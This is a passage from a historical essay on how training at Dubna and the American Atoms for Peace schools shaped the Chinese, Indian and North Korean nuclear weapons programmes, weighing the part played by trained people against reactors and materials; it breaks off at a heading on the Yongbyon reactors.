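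After he returned in December 1960, Wang worked on nuclear weapons until the 1970s. (Shen and Xia, following a Chinese institutional history, date his departure from Dubna to February 1960.) He took charge of experimental work at the weapons institute, including trials with conventional explosives. A bubble chamber does not resemble a bomb, but Wang could reuse his skill in designing an apparatus to record a very brief event, building it with a team, and judging whether the record was reliable. He had practised much of this since his student days in Berlin. Dubna probably added experience of running a large group with modern equipment, which he could not have had in China.

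Zhou Guangzhao is a better test of what scientists gained at Dubna, because he had not trained abroad before. He went there in 1957, still in his twenties, and became known internationally for his work on the mathematics of particle spin and on a law governing the weak nuclear force. In September 1960 Qian Sanqiang came to Dubna and told the Chinese scientists that the Soviet Union had broken its agreements. Zhou drafted a letter to the nuclear ministry offering to give up basic research for whatever work the country needed, and the physicists Lü Min and He Zuoxiu also asked to go home. Zhou returned in February 1961. In May he became deputy head of the weapons institute's theory section, according to *Zhou Guangzhao and China’s endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology* (Wu, Wang and He, 2025).

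A Soviet adviser had described a bomb to Chinese officials and given them a few figures aloud. In April 1960 the section's theorists, most of them new graduates, began to calculate how that bomb would behave, to check their own methods. After a month they had an answer, but one figure was very different from the adviser's. They changed the method and tried again, nine times in all. Their results agreed with one another but not with the Soviet figure. Peng Huanwu, the deputy director who supervised them, insisted that they explain the difference before going on.

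Zhou checked all nine calculations with a hand-cranked calculator and found no errors. He then used a general physical limit on the work an explosion can do to show that the Soviet figure was impossible. This ended more than nine months of argument and allowed the design work to continue.

Zhou's former institute tells this story in his honour, so it may exaggerate his part. Even in its account, the young graduates already had the right answer when he arrived. They lacked a reason to trust it over the word of a Soviet expert, and Zhou had the confidence and the knowledge of physics to give them one. His case also shows that explicit knowledge can be of little use without people able to judge it. The spoken figures gave the theorists a target, but one figure was wrong, and they lost most of a year because of it. The error may have been a slip in someone's notes or a deliberate deception, and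 Wu and colleagues do not explain it.

Zhou Guangzhao and Deng Jiaxian, who headed the section, wrote the theoretical design of the first bomb, which ran to more than a hundred pages. Shortly before the test, Premier Zhou Enlai asked how likely the bomb was to go off too early, and Zhou Guangzhao's team repeated its calculations before assuring him that the risk was negligible.

Zhou's training in particle physics had not covered the theory of explosives and shock waves. Deng did not know it at the start either, so the whole section held study sessions once or twice a week. Zhou later attributed the programme's speed to the state's decision to transfer scientists who had already done first-rate basic research. None of them had worked on nuclear weapons, but they could lead young people into an unfamiliar subject and work it out from the beginning. On this account, the most useful thing he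 brought from Dubna was practice at solving problems that nobody around him knew how to solve.

Other scientists brought more specific skills to the weapons programme. The mathematician Zhou Yulin, who had earned his doctorate in Moscow, joined the weapons theorists in 1960 and led their numerical simulation work. The experimental physicist Tang Xiaowei, who went to the Soviet Union in 1956, later measured weapons tests and helped confirm on site that the principle of the Chinese hydrogen bomb worked.

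Many of the scientists at Dubna had careers outside weapons work. Chen names eight of them, including the accelerator physicist Fang Shouxian, who later helped build China's particle collider in Beijing. Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021), in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*, conclude that the returnees became "a new force" in China's nuclear industry and advanced its weapons, particle theory and accelerators. That is a reasonable description of the group, but without a count of those who entered weapons work, it is hard to tell whether Dubna supplied a large share of the designers or a few outstanding ones.

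### Training in Europe, the United States and China

Most of the senior weapons scientists had trained in the West. Chen lists seven who moved to the weapons institute. Five had studied in Britain or North America, Wang Ganchang had his doctorate from Berlin, and only Zhou Guangzhao had no Western education. Liu and Sun, in *Sino-British Scientific Interactions and the Early Development of China’s Nuclear Industry*, describe how Chinese nuclear scientists returned from Britain around 1949 with advanced technical knowledge and experience of production.

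| | Scientific training | Time in the Soviet Union | Part in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian Sanqiang | Paris, with Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie | Study visit, 1955 | Built up the research institute and started work on the hydrogen bomb |
| Peng Huanwu | Edinburgh, under Max Born | Study visit, 1955 | Directed the theorists |
| Deng Jiaxian | Purdue University, United States | None | Led the theoretical design of the first atomic bomb |
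| Wang Ganchang | Berlin, under Lise Meitner | Dubna, 1956–1960 | Led experiments |
| Zhou Guangzhao | China, under Peng Huanwu | Dubna, 1957–1961 | Theory of both bombs |
| Zhou Yulin | China and Moscow | Doctorate, 1957 | Numerical simulation |
| Yu Min | China | None | Led the breakthrough on the hydrogen bomb |

Qian returned to China in 1948 after eleven years in France. He planned to set up a nuclear research centre in Beijing, but the American embassy intervened and the then Chinese government cancelled the plan. After 1949 the communists gave him an institute to run. When the Soviet offer came in 1955, China therefore already had a research group under experienced physicists who could decide what to ask for and whom to send. The Soviet Union then enlarged and equipped this group.

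Credit is hard to divide precisely because the scientists also taught one another. Peng learned theoretical physics in Edinburgh and taught it to Zhou in China. Zhou then went to Dubna, came back to work under Peng, and lectured to graduates who had never left the country. The list of leaders also leaves out the engineers, chemists and technicians in the plants, where Soviet training mattered most. A theorist could learn a good deal from journals, but the staff of an enrichment plant needed to learn their jobs beside people who had run one.

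Qian's institute went on to train others. Chen reports that between 1959 and July 1965 the institute transferred 914 scientists and engineers to other organisations and trained 1,706 people for the nuclear ministry's institutes and factories. The Chinese Academy of Sciences assigned more than 30 of its institutes to over 300 projects for the weapons programme. Most of this happened after the Soviet advisers had stopped helping. Chinese chemists studied and improved a Soviet process for extracting plutonium, for example, and then designed one of their own.

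Yu Min led the group that found a workable principle for the hydrogen bomb, although he had never studied abroad. He is the clearest exception to the idea that a bomb programme needs foreign-trained people. However, he worked with colleagues who had trained in Edinburgh, Paris and Dubna, so he may have benefited from foreign training second-hand.

### After the advisers left

In 1960 the Soviet Union cut off its help, but the scientists it had trained stayed in the programme, and China went on to test nuclear weapons. This looks like a natural experiment, in which events happen to change one thing and leave the rest alone. If Soviet equipment and advice had been the essential part, the programme should have stalled.

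By September 1960, only nine of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help with were complete. Shen and Xia report that another nine shut down because Soviet equipment and materials had not arrived. In other projects, Chinese engineers had not yet mastered the key technology and often had to start again. The lack of equipment closed projects, while the lack of advisers mostly delayed them, which suggests that equipment mattered more than skill. The evidence is not conclusive, because Zhou Enlai had told the ministry in 1959 to cut back some programmes and concentrate on the most urgent, and it may have chosen to close the weaker projects.

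The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-west China, was among the projects that survived. It produced the uranium for China's first bomb by gaseous diffusion, which had given the Soviet Union so much trouble in the 1940s. Five Soviet specialists installing its equipment left on 8 July 1960. The Soviet Union had held back its best technology for the fine filters on which the method depends, so Chinese scientists had to develop their own. It is difficult to say whether people or equipment mattered more. The plant could not have run without trained staff, who would have had to design and build one themselves if they had not had the Soviet machinery.

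The timing does not settle the question either. In July 1959 the Chinese leadership expected to need eight years to develop a bomb alone, but it needed a little over five. The estimate may have been too cautious, or the programme may have been further along than its leaders realised. Counting from the decision of January 1955, China took almost ten years, more than twice as long as the Soviet Union, but it started with far less industry and went through a famine.

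Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without its six nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. In October 1964, days before the test, Khrushchev told visiting Japanese politicians that China would be able to explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had supplied technology and equipment and had taught the Chinese how to build one. He also claimed that his government had kept no secrets, which Shen and Xia reject. Their conclusion seems right for the aid as a whole, but the agreements covered uranium mines, factories and a promised bomb model as well as training, so it does not establish how much the training contributed.

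The hydrogen bomb is a cleaner test, because the Soviet Union gave China no workable design for one. In December 1960 Qian's institute set up a small theory group to study the hydrogen bomb while the weapons institute concentrated on the atomic bomb. Yu Min joined the next month, and the group grew to nearly 40 people.

After the weapons institute finished the theory of the atomic bomb in 1963, Peng's group there began its hydrogen bomb work from a Soviet model known as the "layer cake", an atomic bomb that gets extra power from fusion. It is still unclear how Peng obtained the model, and some of the data were missing. According to *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024), the group judged it a dead end after about a year. The theorists then borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 and searched them for clues. They found only a sentence crediting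 the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's, with no hint of what it was.

In January 1965 the ministry merged the two groups. They tried several approaches that failed. That autumn, during a stay in Shanghai, Yu's team found one that worked. Zhou Guangzhao dropped his own line of research to help develop it. China successfully tested the principle on 28 December 1966 and exploded a full-scale bomb on 17 June 1967. By Zhang's count, China went from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test faster than any other nuclear state had.

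China's scientists clearly developed the hydrogen bomb without a teacher, and the one design they had from abroad misled them. But they knew from other countries' tests that such a bomb was possible, and they had an atomic bomb to build on. They also had factories that had benefited from earlier aid, including a production line for fusion fuel that Soviet experts had helped to design in 1958. The central idea came from a group whose leader had trained entirely in China. The hydrogen bomb is therefore good evidence that a country can keep advancing once it has capable scientists and an industry to support them, but much weaker evidence that Soviet training made the difference.

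The effect of what Chinese scientists learned abroad cannot be separated from the effect of the factories China received, because no comparable country had one without the other. But the Soviet withdrawal clearly did not undo the earlier help. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, later called the refusal to deliver the bomb model a blunder, because he thought it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it.

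### China leaves JINR, 1965

China remained a member of JINR for almost five years after the Soviet advisers went home. An institute with a dozen member states was harder to break up than an agreement between two, and Soviet leaders had less reason to close it because it did open physics research. But Liu and colleagues found that the Sino-Soviet quarrel increasingly hampered the work of the Chinese scientists at Dubna.

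Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research met on 7 and 8 June 1965 to discuss research plans for the next five years and changes to the institute's organisation. China's representative voted against the resolutions and announced that his country would leave on 1 July, according to the Wilson Center's *Notice of the Members of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (1965), a Chinese foreign ministry document. China, which had paid a fifth of the institute's budget at the start, lost access to its accelerators. By then China had tested two atomic bombs, and Wang Ganchang and Zhou Guangzhao had been working on weapons for four years.

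## India's scientists and the Atoms for Peace schools, 1945–1974

In August 1965, a month after China left JINR, chemists at Trombay, near Bombay, produced India's first plutonium metal. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device beneath the desert at Pokhran. The government presented it as a peaceful explosion, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, later admitted that it "was a bomb".

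India's partners supplied reactors, materials and training on the promise of peaceful use. Unlike the Soviet specialists who had lectured in China on an actual bomb, none of them is known to have taught Indians to design a weapon. India is therefore a better test than China of how far civil training can advance a bomb programme. But India also received a reactor well suited to making plutonium, so training and equipment arrived together, as they had in China.

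### What the schools taught

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened its International School of Nuclear Science and Engineering on 14 March 1955. The first class had 40 students from 20 countries, according to the laboratory's *Education*. The fullest account of the teaching is in a report by the US Congress's auditors, GAO's *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979). Students learned to produce reactor materials, design and run reactors, and process used fuel. Argonne encouraged each country to send a small group whose members would specialise in different subjects, so that together they could take home an understanding of the whole field, which the British veterans of Los Alamos had lacked.

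The school closed in 1960. A more advanced institute at Argonne, with more individual research, replaced it and ran until 1965. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee offered engineering and physical science graduates a course with nine months of classes and three months of practice in operating reactors or assessing their hazards. Other courses had little to do with weapons. About 300 foreign scientists took a four-week course in handling radioisotopes for research and industry, according to *United States Training of Foreign Nationals in Nuclear Science and Engineering*.

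All of this teaching was unclassified, and none of it covered weapon design. A few hundred foreigners did study enrichment or reprocessing. University professors told GAO that their courses taught the principles of these processes but not the hands-on techniques, and that their students could not build a reprocessing plant without more information and experience. American officials also worried less about the training because a bomb required plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the government concentrated on controlling those materials.

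The laboratories also took in foreigners as researchers when the courses could not meet the visitors' needs. Many were skilled enough to contribute to the laboratories' work while they learned. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the laboratories, called training their most important product after research.

People who never went to America could still learn a great deal by reading. Much of the material came from the United Nations conference at Geneva in August 1955, where Homi Bhabha, head of India's atomic programme, presided. Delegates from 73 nations exchanged more than 1,000 papers, many containing information that governments had previously kept secret. Weiss (2010) writes in *India and the NPT* that French scientists revealed how to extract plutonium from used fuel. France owed some of its skill in this chemistry to Bertrand Goldschmidt's wartime work, so knowledge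 from the Manhattan Project was now reaching countries that had sent nobody to it. Between 1954 and 1968 the United States also gave 87 libraries abroad about 60,000 unclassified documents each.

### How many Indians trained in the United States

Writers on India's bomb often say that about 1,100 Indians trained in the United States. Foreign Policy In Focus, citing George Perkovich's 1999 history of the Indian bomb, reports that over 1,100 went to American facilities between 1955 and 1974. Weiss gives more than a thousand for the same years but describes them as participants in research projects, which is probably more accurate. A table that the Department of Energy supplied to GAO lists 1,367 Indians who took part in research at American government laboratories between 1955 and February 1977. The 1,100 figure is probably an earlier version of the same count.

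| | Years | All foreigners | Indians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne school | 1955–1960 | 413 | 15 |
| Argonne institute | 1960–1965 | 256 | 50 |
| Oak Ridge reactor school | 1959–1965 | 115 | 8 |
| Research at government laboratories | 1955–February 1977 | 13,456 | 1,367 |

Only Britain sent more researchers than India. But the total is a poor measure of how many learned skills useful for weapons, because the laboratories also did a lot of non-nuclear research. The auditors judged that about a tenth of the 1,665 foreigners who worked at Oak Ridge between 1955 and 1977 had been on projects that could even indirectly build such skills. If the same share held for Indians at all the laboratories, about 140 of the 1,100 would have worked on such projects. That is a rough guess, since Oak Ridge may not have been typical.

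The table also does not show how many Indians went home. The auditors interviewed 36 foreign researchers at three laboratories in the late 1970s and found that they typically planned to become American citizens.

The three schools taught only 73 Indians in total. Japan sent 121 people to the same schools and did not build a bomb. GAO names several Argonne alumni who rose to senior posts at home, including the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, but no Indians. GAO's list was only a selection, but the absence of Indians fits what is known of India's nuclear leaders, who had trained before the schools existed.

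### The leaders, the returners and the Trombay graduates

Bhabha, Ramanna and Homi Sethna, a chemical engineer who became a leading figure in the weapons work, did not owe their education to Atoms for Peace. Bhabha took his doctorate at Cambridge in 1935, Ramanna had a doctorate from London, and Sethna had studied at the University of Michigan. Bhabha was back in India when war broke out in 1939. In March 1944 he asked a trust set up by his late uncle, the industrialist Sir Dorabji Tata, to pay for a school of fundamental physics. The Tata Institute of Fundamental Research opened on 1 June 1945, two months before Hiroshima and two years before Indian independence (Sarkar 2022, *Ploughshares and Swords*).

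Like Qian Sanqiang in China, India's scientists could judge what to ask foreign governments for, and they also knew whom to ask. India signed an agreement on reactor technology with France in 1951, two years before Atoms for Peace. Sarkar (2013) argues in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that strong personal ties between French and Indian scientists kept the cooperation going while their foreign ministries quarrelled. The agreement produced joint studies but no reactor. It is still a reason not to separate people and equipment too sharply, because scientists with the right friends can obtain equipment that others cannot.

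The second group trained in North American schools and laboratories after 1954. P. K. Iyengar, who became Ramanna's deputy, worked on neutron scattering in Canada in the 1950s. The group as a whole is hard to trace because by 1979 neither the laboratories nor the American government routinely kept track of former trainees.

The third group trained at home. In 1957 Bhabha's organisation opened a training school at Trombay for new graduates in science and engineering. Engineers there now do about as much coursework as a master's degree requires. Some of the foreign training presumably reached these students through their teachers, just as the physics Peng Huanwu learned in Edinburgh reached young theorists in Beijing. But India no longer had to send people abroad to gain general nuclear competence.

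### From published chemistry to the Trombay plant

On 31 December 1958, the Indian government ordered the construction of a plant at Trombay to extract plutonium from the fuel of the CIRUS reactor, which was itself still under construction. Young engineers and scientists from the training school got the job. Their only experience was coursework, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's official history, *The Tricolours of Nuclear India* (2005).

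From 1959 to 1961 the team worked on the preliminary design and experimented with one of the main pieces of equipment to check the design data and learn how to run it. They had little detailed information apart from papers given at a conference in Brussels. Indian manufacturers had never worked to such demanding specifications, so the team made the equipment itself. The plant began processing radioactive fuel in August 1964.

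If this account is accurate, inexperienced graduates read some papers, worked from first principles and had a plutonium plant running in under six years. By contrast, none of the British laser builders Collins studied succeeded from written sources alone. One reason for the difference may be that chemical engineers can test many of the steps separately, without radioactive fuel, and find their mistakes early.

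But the official account of the plant leaves out an American engineering firm, Vitro International. Weiss says that Vitro did design work for Trombay, and Foreign Policy In Focus says that it won the contract to prepare the blueprints. Indian officials had exaggerated before, when they called the country's first reactor, Apsara, "purely indigenous" at its start-up in the 1950s, although Britain had provided design details and the enriched uranium fuel. However, both accounts of Vitro's role come from critics of India's nuclear policy, and neither explains how detailed the drawings were or how closely the Indians followed them.

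The two versions are compatible. Vitro could have drawn the plans for the plant while the Trombay team tested the equipment, made it, installed it and learned to operate it. If so, the team had more explicit knowledge than it later admitted, but it still had to acquire the practical skill for itself.

The American schools seem to have contributed less to Trombay than American documents and Vitro's engineers did. The Argonne institute taught two methods of reprocessing, but Trombay used neither. The earlier Argonne school had covered reprocessing more generally, and some of its 15 Indian students may have brought home something useful. Few foreigners took part in reprocessing research itself. GAO found only 17 at Argonne who worked on reprocessing or enrichment between 1955 and 1977.

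The Indian staff learned a good deal more from running the plant, which they had considerable trouble with in the early days. In 1963, while it was still being built, the department had begun training more scientific and technical staff, who went on to operate later plants. A larger plant opened at Tarapur, north of Bombay, in 1975, with changes based on what had gone wrong or worked poorly at Trombay. The department later rebuilt the Trombay plant, whose equipment had been exposed to corrosive chemicals for years, using systems that had worked well at Tarapur.

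### A visit to Dubna and the Purnima reactor

The bomb designers needed to understand how plutonium behaves in a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons. In most reactors, including CIRUS, a material called a moderator slows the neutrons down. A bomb has no moderator, so experience with ordinary reactors only partly prepares someone to design one.

In December 1968 and January 1969 Iyengar toured JINR's laboratories at Dubna with three colleagues. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's First Bomb* (2001), which draws on the histories by Perkovich and the journalist Raj Chengappa, reports that a reactor there greatly impressed him. It ran on plutonium, had no moderator and produced very short, intense bursts of neutrons. American weapons scientists had used such machines since the Manhattan Project to study how bombs behave. Iyengar saw that India could use one in the same way.

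India's scientific leaders approved the plan that January, and in March they held the first planning meeting for the reactor, which they called Purnima. Construction began in 1970, after the Trombay plant had separated enough plutonium to fuel it. Purnima started up on 18 May 1972, exactly two years before the test.

The visit shows that brief contact can be enough to pass on something valuable. India was not a member of JINR, and the four men went as guests for a few weeks. They seem to have brought back an idea of what to build and the knowledge that it worked, though they probably did not learn how to build such a reactor in that time. Iyengar could recognise the idea's value because he already knew neutron physics, much as Igor Kurchatov had seen the value of a British report that others in Moscow had ignored. Even if JINR had barred Indians from its staff, it could still have passed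 this on through a tour.

Indian physicists had to do the rest of the work at home. Mahadeva Srinivasan developed the calculations for the reactor in 1970 and became its chief physicist. He was not formally part of the later bomb team, but according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, his expertise underlay the nuclear part of the bomb's design. A group under P. R. Roy had to learn to handle much larger amounts of plutonium than before, and this experience was also useful for the bomb.

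Still, the basic design of the device was complete by the beginning of 1972, several months before Purnima ran, so measurements from the reactor could confirm and refine the design but cannot have been its source. The Indians may have gained as much from building Purnima as from running it, since building it required them to do the calculations and work with the metal.

Gaining this experience also required scarce plutonium, and Purnima needed more of it than a bomb does. A government in a hurry might have put the first available plutonium into a weapon and accepted a greater risk that the weapon would fail.

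### Between fifty and seventy-five scientists

Ramanna and Sethna began a serious effort to develop a nuclear explosive in late 1967, the year after Bhabha died. The team eventually grew to between 50 and 75 scientists according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, or about 75 according to the Nuclear Museum.

India's team of scientists was less than a tenth the size of France's project in 1957, although the French figure covers all staff. The Indians were also making a single device for an underground test, and the military had set no requirements for it. By the late 1960s they could read much more about fission than the French could in 1955. The work still took them more than six years, longer than the French took after opening their weapons centres.

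Much of the work had no connection with what the Atoms for Peace schools taught. Ramanna recruited Rajagopala Chidambaram, who had taken his doctorate in Bangalore, to study how plutonium responds to extreme pressure. The nuclear scientists turned to two defence laboratories, at Pune and Chandigarh, for the explosives. In April 1970 Ramanna sent his electronics expert, Pranab Dastidar, to Pune to start work on the system for detonating them. V. S. Ramamurthy simulated the explosion on a Soviet computer.

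The Indians learned what was specific to weapons by doing the work, as the French had. A few of the leaders had studied abroad, and the whole team started with general nuclear competence. But a country with physicists trained at Argonne and no explosives specialists would have been stuck at this stage.

Politics affected the timetable as much as science did. After China's first test in October 1964, Bhabha argued on the radio for a nuclear deterrent, but Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri agreed only to research on a "peaceful" explosive. On 7 September 1972, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi visited Trombay, where the scientists showed her a wooden model of the device. She told them to build it but not to test it without her permission. The technical work therefore took less time than the interval between the first plutonium metal and the test.

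### Where the plutonium came from

The plutonium for the 1974 explosion came from CIRUS, a reactor whose name stands for Canada, India and the United States. Canada supplied the reactor, which started up in 1960, and the United States sold India ten tonnes of heavy water as its moderator, in a deal that followed the 1955 Geneva conference. India had to promise to use the heavy water peacefully, but the sale did not provide for inspections. According to minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission, India also had to keep the material within its jurisdiction. This condition would have kept the heavy water from other countries, but it did not prevent India from using it to make a bomb.

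American officials had relied on controlling materials to keep training harmless, but at Trombay their government was helping India with both materials and training. As early as 1958, the CIA was exploring whether India might build a bomb, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*.

Weiss thinks that Atoms for Peace "surely advanced" India's timetable. He lists the training of more than a thousand scientists first, followed by the heavy water, Vitro's design work and American help with the power reactors at Tarapur. He also quotes Sethna, who called the initial cooperation agreement the "bedrock" of the Indian programme. The evidence is stronger for the heavy water than for the training. The heavy water can be traced to CIRUS, and the plutonium from CIRUS to the device. Nobody has traced the scientists into the weapons work in the same way, and GAO concluded that it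 was not possible to estimate accurately how much training contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Without CIRUS, India's plutonium extraction plant would have had almost nothing to process when it was ready in 1964, because the Apsara reactor was far too small to make a bomb's worth of plutonium. In 1960 a visiting American executive heard Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru ask Bhabha how long it would take to make an atomic bomb. Bhabha said about a year, and Nehru told him not to do it until he said so. The estimate was wildly optimistic, as India had no separated plutonium and would not have the plant to extract any for another four years.

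The American heavy water would have been easier to replace than the Canadian reactor. India opened its own heavy water plant at Nangal in 1962, so the American supply may have saved only a few years. India could also have bought a reactor elsewhere. Sarkar's working paper shows that France offered to supply the Tarapur power station without inspections, and that India turned the offer down in 1963 because the Americans had better loan terms. Without CIRUS, a government that wanted plutonium might have accepted the French offer.

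If no supplier had been willing, India would have had to build a reactor itself, as it eventually did. Dhruva, a larger research reactor of Indian design, started up at Trombay in August 1985, eleven years after the test. Much of its fuel soon failed, and the engineers had to change the design. CIRUS had also helped them, because they had tested early versions of the fuel there.

Dhruva's date is a poor guide to how quickly India could have built a reactor under pressure, because India already had CIRUS and was in less of a hurry. But its first uranium mine did not start operating until 1967, and even with a finished reactor and a working plutonium plant, India took from 1964 to 1970 to collect enough plutonium for Purnima. Without a foreign reactor, India would probably not have tested a device before the late 1970s, and might well not have done so until the late 1980s or later. This is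 a guess, but it suggests a delay of at least several years and perhaps well over a decade.

If India had instead had CIRUS but sent nobody to the American schools, Ramanna and Sethna would still have had their degrees, and the Trombay school could still have trained the plutonium plant's staff. Some work would have gone more slowly, especially in the 1950s, when the country had few experienced people to teach the others. But the delay is unlikely to have been as long as the one from losing the reactor. The Canadian reactor probably mattered more to India's first bomb than the American training did.

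That judgement applies to the training under Atoms for Peace, not to skill in general. CIRUS would have been of little use for a bomb without chemists to extract the plutonium and physicists to design the device. By the late 1960s India had enough of both, from several sources, so losing one source would have done limited damage. But India had only one large reactor it could use without inspections.

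After the test, Canada and the United States stopped most nuclear supplies to India. The French atomic energy commission congratulated its Indian counterpart by telegram, while the French foreign ministry began renegotiating its contracts. By 1979 the American national laboratories had also largely closed research on reprocessing and enrichment to foreigners, and any Indian applying to work at one of them on any subject needed approval from the Department of Energy's headquarters.

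## North Koreans trained at Dubna, 1956–2026

North Korea, a founding member of JINR, sent scientists to Dubna for almost sixty years, whereas Indian physicists learned something useful there on a tour of a few weeks. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. JINR kept hosting North Koreans until March 2015, by which time their government had tested two more.

The North Koreans at Dubna seem to be the clearest case yet of an international laboratory training people for a bomb programme, but this case is also the hardest to check. North Korea's archives are closed, whereas China and India have published memoirs and official histories of their weapons work. Much of what outsiders know about North Korea's scientists comes from defectors, South Korean newspapers and the reports of diplomats from its former allies.

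### How many went and what they studied

Aleksei Sissakian, then JINR's director, said in 2006 that about 100 North Koreans had passed through the institute since 1956, and that five to eight attended each year. Greenlees reported both figures in the International Herald Tribune article *North Korea's half century quest for nukes*. The figures are consistent if each visitor stayed for two and a half to four years on average, since five to eight people a year over fifty years comes to 250 to 400 person-years.

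Other counts are two or three times higher. Robert Collins, a former US Army analyst, puts the number at more than 300 in *Slaves to the Bomb* (2024), a study for the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, though he notes that some estimates are as low as 250. His figure covers engineers and physicists who completed courses at any Soviet institute, including the Moscow Engineering Physics Institute and the Bauman technical university. If his figure and the count given above are both right, only about a third of the North Koreans who trained in the Soviet Union did so at Dubna.

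The distinction matters because the institutes taught different subjects. The first 30 North Koreans at JINR studied electronic physics, high-energy physics, radiochemistry and radiation chemistry. NTI's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR)* lists fields ranging from theoretical physics and neutron scattering to nuclear medicine. Of these, radiochemistry comes closest to weapons work, because reprocessing depends on it. The Moscow institutes presumably taught more reactor engineering. JINR also had the kind of plutonium-fuelled pulsed reactor that had impressed P. K. Iyengar. A North Korean who worked on it for three years would have learned far more than Iyengar could on a tour, but it is not known whether any did.

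Most of the North Koreans at JINR were novices, according to Woo's *The Peaceful Origins of North Korea's Nuclear Programme* (2022), and Sissakian did not credit any of them with ground-breaking research. Kim Hi-in came closest to such research. North Korea's party newspaper reported that JINR gave him a prize in 1961 for his part in discovering the antisigma-minus hyperon, so he had evidently worked with Wang Ganchang's group. Woo does not trace Kim's later career.

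Even novices were valuable to a country with hardly any physicists. About 80 scientists and engineers had gone north after Japanese rule ended in 1945, and Robert Collins lists only eleven of them as physicists. In June 1956 the heads of North Korea's Academy of Sciences told the Soviet ambassador that they wanted to begin research in nuclear physics but had no literature, trained staff or fissionable material. The first group of 30 trainees may therefore have changed the field in North Korea. Those who went to Dubna in the 1990s joined a much larger profession and probably made less difference.

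If JINR had turned the North Koreans away, some of them could have learned similar physics elsewhere. North Korea signed a nuclear agreement with China in 1959 and sent staff there for basic research. A few scientists studied in East Germany, Canada and Japan, and in 1973 Poland agreed to train three experts in nuclear technology.

### Do Sang-rok's department in Pyongyang

Do Sang-rok, whom North Koreans later called the father of their nuclear physics, studied at Tokyo Imperial University, not at Dubna. He was born in 1903 and graduated in physics in 1930. As a Korean he could not get a permanent post in Japan, so he taught in Korea and Manchuria. After the war he led the physics department at the main university in Seoul until the American military government dismissed him in 1946. Robert Collins attributes the dismissal to left-wing politics, while Woo says the stated reason was embezzlement.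 Do moved to Pyongyang that summer and met Kim Il Sung, the future ruler of North Korea, who was planning a university.

Kim Il Sung University opened that autumn with 1,290 students, 80 of them in physics and mathematics. Do Sang-rok built the department from nothing. Its enrolment tripled within four years, and it produced all 19 of the university's first graduates, in December 1949. Soviet scholars began advising the university in 1948. During the Korean War, staff taught mathematics and physics to 69 students in mountain shelters.

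In 1949, Do Sang-rok, North Korea's leading physicist, published articles that described in principle how to produce plutonium. He also warned that an enrichment plant would have to be so large that it might ruin a country. He therefore understood both routes to fissile material seven years before JINR existed, but he lacked the equipment, money and staff to try either.

He headed the department until he died in 1990, sixteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test. His known contribution was teaching physics, writing textbooks and giving public lectures. Like Qian Sanqiang in China and Homi Bhabha in India, he had trained abroad before nuclear cooperation began and had built an institution that could benefit from it. Dubna then gave some of his department's students experience with machines that the country did not have.

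Sources disagree on when the university began a separate nuclear physics programme. NTI's *Kim Il Sung University* gives both 1959, from the defector Ko Yong Hwan, and 1973, from a South Korean research institute. If the earlier date is right, people returning from Dubna could have started teaching almost at once. Soviet documents that Woo found mention a new but understaffed nuclear physics department as early as December 1956. Robert Collins describes an expansion in the 1970s, when the university set up sections for nuclear physics and radiochemistry and another Pyongyang university opened a department of reactor engineering. The defector and the institute may have been dating different stages of the programme's development.

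A South Korean newspaper cited by NTI reported that by 2009 about 1,000 students a year were graduating from the university's atomic energy department, roughly 100 of them in nuclear physics. If so, the university was producing as many nuclear physicists each year as the number of North Koreans JINR had trained in half a century. The figure of 1,000 is hard to believe, because estimates of the country's whole nuclear workforce range from about 6,000 to 10,000. But even with only ten nuclear physics graduates a year, the university would have matched JINR's total within a decade.

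### Choi Hak Geun and So Sang Guk

Greenlees writes that many former Dubna students hold key positions in the nuclear programme, but he names only one, the physicist Choi Hak Geun, who became minister for the atomic energy industry in 1986. The appointment may have been a reward for diplomatic work. In the late 1970s Choi twice attended the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, in Vienna, and he may also have had a post there. He reportedly found public documents on nuclear energy in the agency's library and sent many of them home.

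The story of the library comes from one person, who wrote a book on North Korea's technocrats. An IAEA spokesman told Greenlees that the agency did not consider the library's papers sensitive. If the story is true, Choi's training as a physicist would have helped him judge which papers were worth sending. The story does not show that he did any weapons work himself.

So Sang Guk seems to have been closer to the centre of the programme, but his link to Dubna is weaker. Physics Today's *The three men behind North Korea's nuclear program* (2016), which summarises a Reuters report, describes him as a 77-year-old physicist who had headed the nuclear physics department at Kim Il Sung University. He had studied in the Soviet Union, where he made contacts who later helped him obtain reactor parts. He would have been a student around 1960, when North Koreans were going to Dubna, but the summary does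 not say where in the Soviet Union he studied. NTI, relying on a South Korean news agency, adds that he managed the nuclear programme's staff and was secretly a member of the country's top defence body, though outsiders cannot confirm this.

The experts Reuters consulted named two other men as crucial: O Kuk Ryol, a general, and Jon Pyong Ho, a weapons procurement official. Only one of the three was a scientist, and even he gets credit for his contacts as well as his physics. Personal ties with French colleagues had helped Indian scientists in the same way. A foreign student can take home contacts who might later supply equipment, and rules about secret documents would not prevent that.

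### The reactors at Yongbyon

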